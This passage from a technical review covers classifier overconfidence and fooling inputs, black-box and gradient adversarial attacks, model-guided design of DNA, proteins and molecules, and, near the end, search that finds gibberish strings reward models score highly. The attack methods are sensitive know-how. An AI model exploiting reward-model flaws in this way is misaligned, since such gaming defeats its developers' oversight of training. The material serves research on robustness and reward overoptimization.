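The experiment shows that high-confidence images are usually close to random noise images, so a search that starts almost anywhere doesn't have far to go. On the networks with the widest high-confidence regions, the squared distance from a random noise image to a high-confidence one was close to 0, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. How widely these regions extend is easy to over-interpret. Random noise already varies in every direction, so a search that changes each noise image only slightly will end on images that vary almost as widely. A region can also extend in nearly all directions and still fill a tiny part of the space.

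Salvatore and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The most robust still had regions with about 250 directions. But for a few classes with unusually narrow regions, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) concludes that larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence but don't remove its underlying cause.

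Generative models have not easily solved this problem. Salehi and colleagues report that models which estimate p(x) directly sometimes give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than normal ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers handle changes in the data better than discriminative ones, but that running them takes an impractical amount of computation, especially for those based on diffusion models.

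In Avida, p(x) wouldn't have helped detect fooling strings. Half of the training strings came uniformly from the whole space, so a fooling string is as likely an input as any other non-replicator. A detector would need the probability of a string among replicators, which is hard to estimate. When Adami and C G scored strings by single-letter frequencies, a very simple model of this kind, the scores of real replicators and near-misses overlapped heavily.

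### Confidence far from the training data

A large family of networks provably gives high confidence far from the training data. These networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1.

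1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is linear, f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k. A straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the ray αx eventually stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j), which grows in proportion to α.
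3. The confidence in k is 1 / (1 + sum over j of e^(−lead over j)), and every term in the sum shrinks to 0.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights v in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. "Almost any" excludes only the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent the high confidence, because the top class's lead still grows without limit.

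A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. Each of its units responds to the distance from a stored point x_l, usually a training example, and the logits are weighted sums of these responses:

f_k(x) = sum over l of w_kl × e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the stored points, every response is close to 0. The logits are then nearly equal, and each of the K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. The confidence is within ε of 1/K whenever the squared distance to the nearest stored point is at least

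(1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the sum over all units of the absolute difference between two classes' weights, for whichever two classes make it largest.

Neither result transfers directly to the inputs that hill-climbing uses, because those inputs are bounded. A pixel can't be brighter than the maximum, and two nine-letter strings can differ in at most nine positions. The ReLU theorem guarantees nothing within such limits, but Hein and colleagues found that the construction often still works. They multiplied random noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of between 1.5 and 28 depending on the dataset, and then clipped every pixel value to the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. On CIFAR-10 the median factor was 8.1, which pushes almost 90% of the values to maximum brightness,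 so a typical image would be mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots, rather like the canvases that hill-climbing produces.

For RBF networks, the bound can limit confidence on strings if the units are narrow enough. Suppose an RBF classifier for Avida stored all 57,872 training strings, with a weight difference of 1 for each, and represented each letter by 26 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The squared distance between two strings is then twice their Hamming distance. With γ = 1, the bound guarantees a confidence between 0.49 and 0.51 only for strings that differ from every stored string in at least eight positions, and there are practically no such strings. With γ = 2, it guarantees this for strings that differ in at least four positions, which are over 98% of all strings.

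*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, combines the two designs by using a ReLU network to compute features and a second model to estimate how densely the training data cover them. Under mild conditions, that density goes to 0 along almost every ray, so the combined system can detect when an input is far from the training data.

### Are all methods vulnerable?

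In a footnote, Gupta and Adami limit their claim about all machine-learning methods to the ones they had tested that fit a probability distribution. They describe the random forest as showing only "minor resistance". That understates its resistance, since 26% of the climbs from random starts on the random forest found a real replicator, compared with none on the reference network.

The forest's success plausibly comes from how it ranks the strings it accepts, which is what matters for a climb. A lower error rate can't explain it, because the forest's test accuracy of 99.90% means about seven errors, and if these were all false positives, it would accept more false strings than the reference network does. A forest averages many decision trees, and each tree checks several letters in sequence, so it responds to combinations of letters rather than to a sum. A false string accepted by 60% of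 the trees gets a confidence of around 0.6, which leaves the climb room to continue towards strings that nearly all the trees accept. This explanation hasn't been established, and plateaus may also have stopped some climbs early.

The evidence on RBF networks is less direct. In *Vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples*, Vidnerová and Neruda (2016) used a genetic algorithm to alter ten handwritten digits so that a classifier would label them as zeros. The algorithm always fooled an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network and a decision tree. It never fooled an RBF network or a support vector machine (SVM) with the same kind of local units. The SVM was still 98% accurate, the same as the ordinary network. In *Vulnerability of classifiers to evolutionary generated adversarial examples* (2020), they again found local units less vulnerable, but not immune.

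However, these were adversarial examples, which had to stay close to a real digit. The linear SVM also resisted every attempt in 2016, but every climb in Avida fooled a linear SVM. Resistance to small alterations is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to inputs built from scratch. Gupta and Adami tested no SVM with local units and no RBF network, so their comparison leaves out the most promising candidates.

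A much simpler method refutes the general claim. It learns from the same examples, but scores each string by how few letters separate it from the nearest replicator in the training set. Correcting any one of the differing letters always improves the score, so the only local optima are the training replicators. Given enough queries, every climb ends on a real replicator, but always one that was already in the training set. If the method accepted every string within one letter of a training replicator, it would have at most 6.5 million false positives, compared with the network's estimated 3 billion. It would probably still recognise most of the held-out replicators because they are so clustered.

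## Comparison with gradient attacks, small perturbations and input reduction

Greedy hill-climbing is one of several ways to search for a classifier's errors. Others use gradients, start from real inputs, or limit how far an input may change, and these choices affect which errors a search can find.

### Gradient ascent from noise

Someone with white-box access can replace random proposals with gradients. Starting from an image x of random noise, each step changes all the pixel values at once, in the direction that raises the confidence p in the target class fastest. A common form of the update is

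x ← clip(x + η ∇ log p(x))

where ∇ log p(x) lists the slope of the log-confidence for every pixel value, η is the step size, and clip moves any value outside the permitted range back to its nearest limit.

The logarithm matters most at the start, when the confidence is low. If p is the confidence and m is the logit margin, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of m, while the slope of log p is (1 − p) times the slope of m. At a confidence of 0.0001, gradient steps on p would therefore be about 10,000 times smaller than steps on m, while steps on log p would be almost the same size as steps on m. A greedy climb avoids this problem because it only checks whether the score rose.

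Computing one gradient takes about as much computation as a few queries. Estimating the same gradient from confidences alone takes two queries per pixel value. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, that is 536,406 queries for a single step, according to *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from noise, with a step size of 0.01. This produced images, which they call "non-examples", for all ten MNIST digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each dataset, they tested one ordinary network and two that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to make them harder to classify. All the networks classified their non-examples with 100% confidence.

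Adversarial training had some effect. A few of the digits from one adversarially trained network were almost recognisable, and the "ship" images from the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had more blue near the corners. But this training only covers inputs very close to real images. On CIFAR-10 it allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, so random noise was far outside that range.

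When gradient ascent succeeds, it shows that a search starting from noise can reach a region where the classifier is confident, and it usually needs far less computation than hill-climbing. A failure is harder to interpret, because some defences, such as defensive distillation, make the gradients useless without removing the errors. Hill-climbing has also outperformed gradient-guided search on some small networks.

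### Gradients for letters and words

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a letter can't become slightly more like another letter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, handle this by representing each letter as a list of numbers, with 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for all the others. Swapping letter a for letter b at position i then lowers one number from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss J is

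ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

where x_i(a) is the number for letter a at position i. The loss is high when the classifier has low confidence in the correct label, so the attack chooses the swap with the largest estimated increase. To climb towards a target class, one would use the log-confidence in that class instead of J. A single gradient for a nine-letter string contains 9 × 26 = 234 slopes, enough to estimate the effect of all 225 possible swaps without testing each one.

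Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorts news articles into four topics. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and kept the ten most promising versions at each step. For more than 90% of articles, the attack made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. A greedy attack that kept only one version at each step did worse, especially when high confidence was required.

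The estimate is exact if the logit is a sum of separate contributions from each letter. In the two-letter example, the slope at cc is 4 for a and −4 for c, so the estimated gain from changing a c to an a is 8, which matches the logit's actual rise from −12 to −4.

With a neural network, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(3v − 1), where v is 1 if a certain letter is present and 0 if it isn't. Without the letter, the unit's input is −1, so its output and slope are both 0. The estimated effect of adding the letter is therefore 0, but adding it raises the output to 2. HotFlip would overlook this swap, which a single query would reveal.

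Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give this kind of kink as one of two reasons why gradient attacks on text often fail. The other is that words with similar meanings can be far apart in the network's numerical representation, while a slope only describes the immediate surroundings of the current word.

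One study compared three ways of replacing up to 20% of the words in a text with near-synonyms. On a fake-news classifier, choosing replacements by their effect as estimated from gradients succeeded 12.8% of the time. Choosing them by the classifier's actual score succeeded 28.4% of the time but took about seven times as long. The study's own method uses gradients to select up to five influential words, then tests combinations of replacements on the classifier. It succeeded 45.4% of the time and took one and a half times as long as the gradient method. The ranking was the same for spam and restaurant reviews. Part of the improvement may come from replacing several words together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using gradients.

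Lei and colleagues also identified conditions that guarantee greedy replacement will do reasonably well. If each change helps less once other changes have been made, a property called submodularity, then repeatedly making the best available change achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the greatest possible gain. They proved that two simplified kinds of text network have this property. The property fails when two changes help only in combination, which is also when a greedy climb is most likely to get stuck.

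### Small changes to real images

Like hill-climbing, several attacks on real images need only the classifier's confidences. They look for adversarial examples, so they limit the total change to the image, and they usually work by lowering the confidence in the correct label.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used a greedy local search. It first tests changes to a random 10% of an image's pixels and ranks them by how much each one lowers the confidence in the correct label. It then alters the five best and looks for the next candidates nearby. This is closer to steepest ascent than to random proposals, although the search has no rejection step and applies the five best changes even if they raise the confidence in the correct label.

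On one ImageNet network, the attack raised the error rate from 58% to 94% and altered 0.43% of the pixels in the images it succeeded on. But the network's average confidence in its new, wrong labels was only 0.29. A system that sent low-confidence images to a person would catch many of these errors, so they would not count as blind spots. On CIFAR-10 the average confidence was higher, between 0.47 and 0.77 depending on the network.

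*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which is closer to the greedy climb. SimBA picks a random direction, such as one channel of one pixel, and adds a small amount ε to the image in that direction. If the confidence in the correct label falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting ε. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a version that keeps changes that raise the confidence in a target class, which is the same acceptance rule as the greedy climb's.

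The paper on driving systems also gives a limit on the total change δ after T steps:

‖δ‖² ≤ Tε²

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the directions are at right angles to one another. With ε = 0.2, a thousand steps produce a change of length at most 6.3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 channel values of an ImageNet picture, that would be less than 2% of the brightness range per value. SPOOF, in contrast, has no limit on how far it can move from its black canvas.

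SimBA is still in use, and the 2025 paper calls it a strong baseline among black-box attacks. Changing neighbouring pixels in groups can reduce the number of queries it needs, and *DP-TRAE* (2025) does this in a method for protecting image privacy. Grouping might also speed up a climb from a blank canvas. Dividing a 224 × 224 image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels leaves 2,352 channel values to change instead of 150,528, although the finished image would probably be less sparse.

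*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also works on patches. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions, keeps those that improve the score, and stays close to the largest change allowed. When any wrong label counted as success, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best earlier attack of its kind. It could also outperform white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. Because it doesn't use gradients, defences that only hide or distort them have no effect on it.

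### Genetic attacks

GenAttack keeps a small population of images, usually six, each made of the original picture plus limited noise. It combines and mutates the better images and always carries the best one over to the next generation. Its score is the logarithm of the target's confidence minus the logarithm of the sum of the other confidences, which equals the logit margin.

In GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues gave each picture a random target class and limited changes to each pixel value to 5% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Successful attacks took a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 and 11,081 on ImageNet. An earlier method that estimated gradients from confidences needed more than 2 million on each. But GenAttack stops as soon as the classifier ranks the target class first, so its success rate is weak evidence of how confident the classifier became.

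GenAttack also succeeded on 89% of ImageNet pictures when the system compressed every picture as a JPEG before classifying it, though this took more queries and a looser limit of 15%. Compression had stopped most of the nearly blank images made for CLIP and DINOv3 from working, but those searches had queried the models without compression. A search that queries the whole system can keep only the changes that survive compression.

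*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) compared a genetic search with a greedy one on text. Both could replace up to 20% of the words in film reviews with near-synonyms that fitted the context. The genetic search fooled the classifier on 97% of reviews and the greedy search on 52%. When volunteers read the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

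In Avida, the greedy climb raised confidence faster than either population search. The different constraints may explain why the order was reversed for reviews. An Avida climb can change any letter repeatedly, so an early mistake does little harm, whereas a poor early replacement in a review uses up some of the limited number of changes allowed. The genetic search can also combine good replacements from two different versions of the review.

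All these attacks can only find errors close to real inputs. A classifier may make very few such errors and still be confident about large regions of nonsense inputs, as the results for linear SVMs suggested.

### Removing the evidence

Input reduction starts with a real input and removes parts of it for as long as the classifier gives the same answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied it to questions. They defined the importance of word i as

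importance of word i = p(x) − p(x without word i)

where p is the confidence in the original answer. At each step, the method deletes the word with the lowest importance, which it estimates from a gradient to save queries.

In one example, the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and the accompanying paragraph contained the answer. Input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, input reduction cut questions about paragraphs to 2.3 words.

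The intermediate steps show where the network first fails. Another question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph describes both teams' practice sites. The method deletes "Broncos" first. No one could then tell which team the question is about, but the network's confidence hardly changes. This failure occurs several steps before the question becomes obvious nonsense.

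People did much worse on the reduced questions. Their score on the paragraph task fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%. But in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy on "neutral" pairs fell only from 55% to 53%. The networks had no way to mark a question as unanswerable, so they had to give some answer, but it was a mistake to remain so confident in it.

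Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. It repeatedly masks the pixel whose masking lowers the confidence least, to find a small set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a threshold. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so testing every remaining pixel at each step takes about 525,000 queries. An ImageNet image would take billions, so they used gradients to mask its pixels in batches.

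On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average fewer than 5% of a picture's pixels to reach 99% confidence. They were slightly more confident about pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels than about the full pictures. Four people who tried to classify the reduced pictures were right only 19% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. An adversarially trained network had the same problem. On ImageNet, about 9% of a picture was enough for 90% confidence, and the pixels that were kept were often in the background. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table.

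These reduced pictures resemble the fooling images that Kumano and colleagues built by adding pixels to a blank canvas, five in all, until the classifier was confident. Reduction instead removes nearly all of a photograph's pixels while the classifier stays confident. The remaining pixels keep their original position and colour, so the misleading evidence was already in the photograph.

Carter and colleagues argue that the remaining pixels contain real patterns in the dataset, not just quirks of one network. New networks trained on the reduced pictures alone were about 95% accurate on reduced test pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reduction kept pixels that supported the original network's prediction, in both the training and test pictures. The arrangement of the pixels could therefore reveal that prediction, even if their colours carried little information about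 the object. Consistent with this, another ordinary network of the same design classified only 26% of the reduced pictures correctly. But networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached about 50% accuracy, so even a few scattered pixels carry some information about the object.

Removal is particularly good at finding evidence that a classifier ought to require but doesn't. In Avida, one could take a working replicator with a single x, the instruction for dividing, and replace that x with each of the other 25 letters. None of the resulting programs could divide. If the network still classified any of them as a replicator with high confidence, 25 queries would have exposed a blind spot one letter away from a real replicator. However, removal is unlikely to find fooling inputs that have nothing in common with any real input.

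### Sampling typical inputs at a chosen confidence

Most of the inputs that hill-climbing finds would never occur in practice. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, instead look for ordinary inputs that produce a chosen confidence p\*. They draw inputs x with a probability proportional to

q(x) × e^(−(p(x) − p\*)² / (2σ²))

where q(x) is how common x is in a chosen data distribution, p(x) is the classifier's confidence, and σ sets how far the confidence may stray from the target. They used σ = 0.05. If the target is 1, an input with a confidence of 0.9 has its weight multiplied by e^(−2), or 0.14, so it has to be about seven times as common as an input with a confidence of 1 to turn up equally often. At a confidence of 0.5, the factor is e^(−50), which practically rules the input out.

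One of their tests used computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. The program that draws each scene has a list of its contents, so nobody has to judge whether the classifier is right. To find confident errors, they left out one shape and searched for scenes where the classifier was sure that shape was present. In one scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder lowered this to 0.1%.

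The method also found scenes that the classifier confidently but wrongly labelled as having two cylinders. The 15,000-image test set contained no confident error of that kind. The classifier was only about 60% accurate, so this is weaker evidence of how often a highly accurate classifier makes such errors without its test set revealing them.

For these scenes, Booth and colleagues used a form of the Metropolis rule, which needs only the classifier's confidences. For digits and clothing, they also used gradients and had to learn q(x) with a generative model, so those results depend on how well that model represents real pictures. The method is also limited to inputs that a fairly small set of numbers can describe. They warn that finding no errors doesn't prove there are none.

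Sampling can also estimate the classifier's precision, which the endpoints of a climb can't do reliably. A sampler that runs long enough returns confidently classified inputs in proportion to how common they are, so the fraction that truly belong to the class estimates precision at that confidence. In Avida, the classifier accepts roughly 80,000 non-replicators for every replicator, so this estimate would take several hundred thousand samples.

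### The methods side by side

The costs below come from different classifiers and tasks, so they indicate scale and don't rank the methods.

| Method | Access | Start | Constraint | Reported or calculated cost | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy hill-climbing | Confidences | Blank or random input | None beyond valid symbols or pixel values | 300 queries per Avida program; 50,000 per ImageNet picture | Confidence without the target property, if an independent check confirms its absence |
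| Gradient ascent from noise | Weights | Random noise | Valid pixel values | 100 gradient steps | A confident region within reach of noise |
| HotFlip | Weights | Real text | At most 10% of characters | One gradient per candidate at each step | A few character changes alter the label |
| Greedy local search | Confidences | Real image | At most 750 pixels | Up to 500 queries per round after the first | A few pixels alter the label, often at low confidence |
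| SimBA | Confidences | Real image | Small total change | One or two queries per step | Small changes add up to an error |
| GenAttack | Confidences | Real image plus noise | At most 5% per pixel value on ImageNet | Median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet | A chosen wrong label is close to a real image |
| Input reduction | Weights, or confidences at a higher cost | Real question | Deletions only | About one gradient per deleted word | The classifier doesn't need words that people need |
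| Pixel masking | Confidences; weights for large images | Real image | Masking only | About 525,000 queries per CIFAR-10 picture | A few original pixels are enough for high confidence |
| Bayes-TrEx | Confidences; weights for some datasets | An input from the chosen distribution | Inputs must be typical | 500 samples in about 31 minutes for rendered scenes | A confident error on an input that could plausibly occur |

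## Searching a learned score for useful results: DNA, proteins, molecules and reward models

Biologists and chemists use the same kind of hill-climbing to design useful DNA, proteins and other molecules. They start from a random sequence or a known molecule and make small changes that raise a trained model's score. If they have the resources, they then make the result in a laboratory and test it. The share of designs that worked varied by project, from almost none to most.

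### Enhancers from random DNA

An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that switches on a gene in particular types of cell. Proteins bind to short patterns of letters within it, some activating the gene and others repressing it. In *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023) designed enhancers for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron in the fruit fly's brain. They scored sequences with DeepFlyBrain, a neural network trained on DNA regions that proteins can reach in some types of brain cell but not in others. It gives each sequence a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of 81 classes of cell.

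The search used steepest ascent on the Kenyon-cell score. Each climb started from a random string of 500 DNA letters, with letter frequencies matched to those of real fly DNA, and each step scored all 1,500 possible single-letter changes. Fifteen steps take 22,500 evaluations and alter at most 3% of the letters. Over 6,000 random starts, the score typically rose from about 0 to nearly 1 in 15 changes, and only 3% of the strings still scored below 0.5. The first changes tended to destroy repressor binding sites, which random DNA contains by chance. Other changes created activator binding sites, and some single changes did both.

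Taskiran and colleagues picked 13 of the finished sequences at random and inserted each into the genome of living flies, next to a gene for a fluorescent protein. Ten of them made the Kenyon cells glow and left other cells dark, two failed, and one was inconclusive. With only 13 tests, the true success rate could be from about 46% to 95%, but other targets gave similar results. Starting from the same random strings, the climb produced working enhancers for a type of glial cell in four of six cases. With a different network, seven of ten designs for human melanoma cells were about as active as natural enhancers, and none was active in melanoma cells of another type.

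de Almeida, Schaub and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo*, used neural networks to design enhancers for five tissues of the fly embryo. Mammals are harder, partly because much of the data on enhancer activity comes from cultured cells, which, as *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) points out, do not represent the full range of tissues in an animal. The published version of that study, *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026), therefore pre-trained its networks on accessibility data from the whole genome and then fine-tuned them on enhancers that earlier experiments had tested for particular tissues. It used both sets of networks to guide the designs, which it then tested in mouse embryos.

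### Proteins that a structure predictor is confident about

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and their order determines how the chain folds. AlphaFold2 predicts the folded structure from the sequence and reports its confidence in the prediction. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used this confidence as a score to increase. They wanted new proteins whose identical copies would assemble into symmetric rings, so they added a symmetry term to the score. Starting from random sequences of 65 to 130 amino acids, a Monte Carlo search typically settled on a structure within a few hundred steps.

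They chose 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on both of AlphaFold2's confidence measures and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were marginally soluble, none had both the expected number of copies and a light-absorption profile that matched the predicted structure.

Wicky and colleagues then kept the designed shapes but discarded the sequences. A second neural network, ProteinMPNN, takes the path of a protein's backbone through space and proposes sequences that should fold along it. They used it to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, then used AlphaFold2 to check that these were still predicted to assemble as intended. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022) also reports this rescue of the failed designs.

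| | Sequences from the climb | Sequences from ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Expressed at high levels | Virtually none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Assembly confirmed by a precise mass measurement | None | At least 21 |

In the seven cases where Wicky and colleagues obtained crystal structures, the backbone atoms were typically within 0.6 ångströms of the design, less than the width of an atom. The climb had evidently found workable shapes but given them sequences that didn't work. The comparison slightly favours ProteinMPNN, because its designs had to pass a stricter confidence threshold, but that could hardly explain a 27-fold difference in yield.

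Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had produced "adversarial sequences", for which AlphaFold2 gave confident predictions despite their unrealistic physical properties. They compared these sequences to the unrealistic images produced by maximising an image classifier's output. An independent structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, supports this explanation. It confidently predicted the structures of almost all of ProteinMPNN's sequences, but not those of most of the original ones. Running it first would have ruled out most of the 150 failures without any laboratory work.

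### Molecules and control classifiers

Drug designers often search for molecules that a classifier predicts will act on a particular protein. Making and testing the molecules is expensive, so in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) checked the search results with other classifiers. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the experiment in detail and repeat it.

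For each of three datasets, Renz and colleagues split the data in half and trained three random forests. The first was trained on one half, and its confidence guided the search for molecules. The second, the model control, was trained on the same half with a different random seed. The third, the data control, was trained on the other half. As the guiding score rose, the two control scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one classifier or of its training data, and suggested stopping it once the control scores no longer improved.

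Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the three classifiers agreed before the search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added close variants of those molecules, and found large disagreements on these molecules too. In one dataset, the molecules that the guiding classifier scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, got less than 0.2 from the data control. A search that visited only ordinary molecules could therefore have produced the same gap. The datasets contained 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so some classifiers had only about 20 positive examples to learn from.

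They then designed two tests in which the classifiers agreed better from the start. In one, they split the data into pairs of similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. In the other, they used larger forests and required at least three training examples in each leaf of a tree. They also started the searches from held-out molecules in the same dataset rather than a general chemical database. The gap between the guiding and control scores largely disappeared.

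The objection seems right about the source of the gap, but it is less reassuring about the search. Selecting for a high score also selects for overestimates, so someone who wants an active molecule is no better off if the classifier's errors existed before the search began. Agreement among the three classifiers is also weak evidence that a molecule is active, since they learned from similar data and can make the same mistakes. In the improved tests, one of the search methods still produced chemically implausible molecules, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though the control scores had kept pace with the optimised score. Control classifiers can help find errors peculiar to one model, but the molecules have to be tested in a laboratory to find errors that all the models share.

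Another approach is to restrict the search to molecules that resemble the training data. The method in *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) does this, and it improved molecules at least as well as the best alternatives while giving more realistic results. The paper also found that every method it compared produced molecules scoring far above anything in the dataset, and treated this as a warning sign.

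### Why some climbs find the real thing

The enhancer search worked because many of the high-scoring sequences it reached were real enhancers, even though enhancers may be very rare among all sequences. Taskiran and colleagues note that finding one by generating random sequences takes 100 million to 1 billion of them. This is not a measured frequency, but it suggests that enhancers for a given cell type may be about as rare as replicators in Avida, which make up one string in 150 million. About three in four of the fly designs worked, so a laboratory needs to test about 1.3 designs for each success. Gupta and Adami's warning against using their classifier to search for replicators makes sense when nearly every result is false, but it doesn't apply to a score like this one.

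Part of the explanation is probably that enhancers have loose requirements. Taskiran and colleagues found that a 49-letter sequence with just three binding sites worked in the fly, and that activity grew as a sequence gained more and stronger activator sites. A model that mostly adds up favourable features will therefore often be right about an enhancer but often wrong about a replicator, because no number of other instructions can make up for a missing instruction to divide.

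The training data also differed. DeepFlyBrain had to distinguish DNA that is accessible in Kenyon cells from DNA that is accessible in other brain cells, a much harder contrast than the one between replicators and random strings. It also learned what disables an enhancer. Taskiran and colleagues used the model to choose changes that would create repressor sites in six working enhancers, leaving all the activator sites intact, and all six enhancers stopped working. AlphaFold2, by contrast, learned mainly from proteins with known structures, which necessarily fold, so it had little opportunity to learn which plausible-looking sequences don't fold.

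A third difference is how much of the sequence the search could change. The enhancer climb stopped after changing at most 15 of 500 letters, whereas the protein search could replace most of a chain of about 100 amino acids. Wicky and colleagues blame overfitting during the search, and note that choosing among ProteinMPNN's sequences took dozens of evaluations rather than hundreds. The number of evaluations can't be the full explanation, though, because the enhancer climb compared 22,500 variants for each design.

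Making more changes even helped with the enhancers, as some of the fly sequences were inactive after ten changes but worked after fifteen. Taskiran and colleagues also found places in the fly genome that scored highly although they were not accessible in Kenyon cells. Six changes turned three of the four they tested into working enhancers, and the fourth worked after five more. In this range, a higher score still meant a better chance of success. Nobody has varied the training data, the distance and the tolerance of the target separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

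### Reward models and single-token answers

Developers of language models run a similar search on a much larger scale. They collect pairs of answers, have people mark the better one in each pair, and train a reward model to give that answer a higher score, or reward. The difference between two answers' scores is usually treated as the logit of the probability that people prefer one to the other. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This changes the probabilities of answers instead of editing one answer symbol by symbol, but it likewise favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

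Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. There are few enough tokens to test every one-token answer to a question, and Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Testing every token always finds the highest-scoring one, whereas hill-climbing can get stuck on a lower-scoring one.

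The top answers mostly made sense. A reward model with 2 billion parameters put "LOVE" first, and a slightly larger one from the same developer put "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked answers were more troubling. The larger model gave some of its lowest scores to fragments of code and to the word "homosexuals", and the smaller one ranked "blacks" close to words for killers and massacres. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in the answers people rejected as unsafe, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

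They also compared the reward models' rankings with one from a website where about 12,500 people had judged more than 7,000 things, people and concepts in pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The reward models averaged 0.55 with one another but only 0.29 with the human ranking. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Some disagreement with the human ranking is unsurprising, because the website's users are not a representative sample and could see pictures. The disagreement among reward models is harder to excuse, because developers commonly treat models with similar training as interchangeable.

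Even ten tokens allow about 10^54 combinations, too many to test exhaustively, so for longer answers Christian and colleagues used gradients to propose token swaps, much as HotFlip does for letters. On the smaller model, surrounding "LOVE" with the asterisks that mark bold type raised its reward from 4.6 to 9.0. With a prompt for the worst thing ever and no one-word limit, the search produced an ungrammatical string that starts with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!" The same reward model that ranked single words sensibly gave high rewards to gibberish once the search could combine tokens freely. It is less clear that training a language model would lead to such strings, because it starts from fluent text and usually includes a penalty for moving away from it.

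### Optimising a reward too far

Developers measure how far training has moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new one. It is 0 if nothing has changed. A common conservative method is to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the KL divergence within a budget K:

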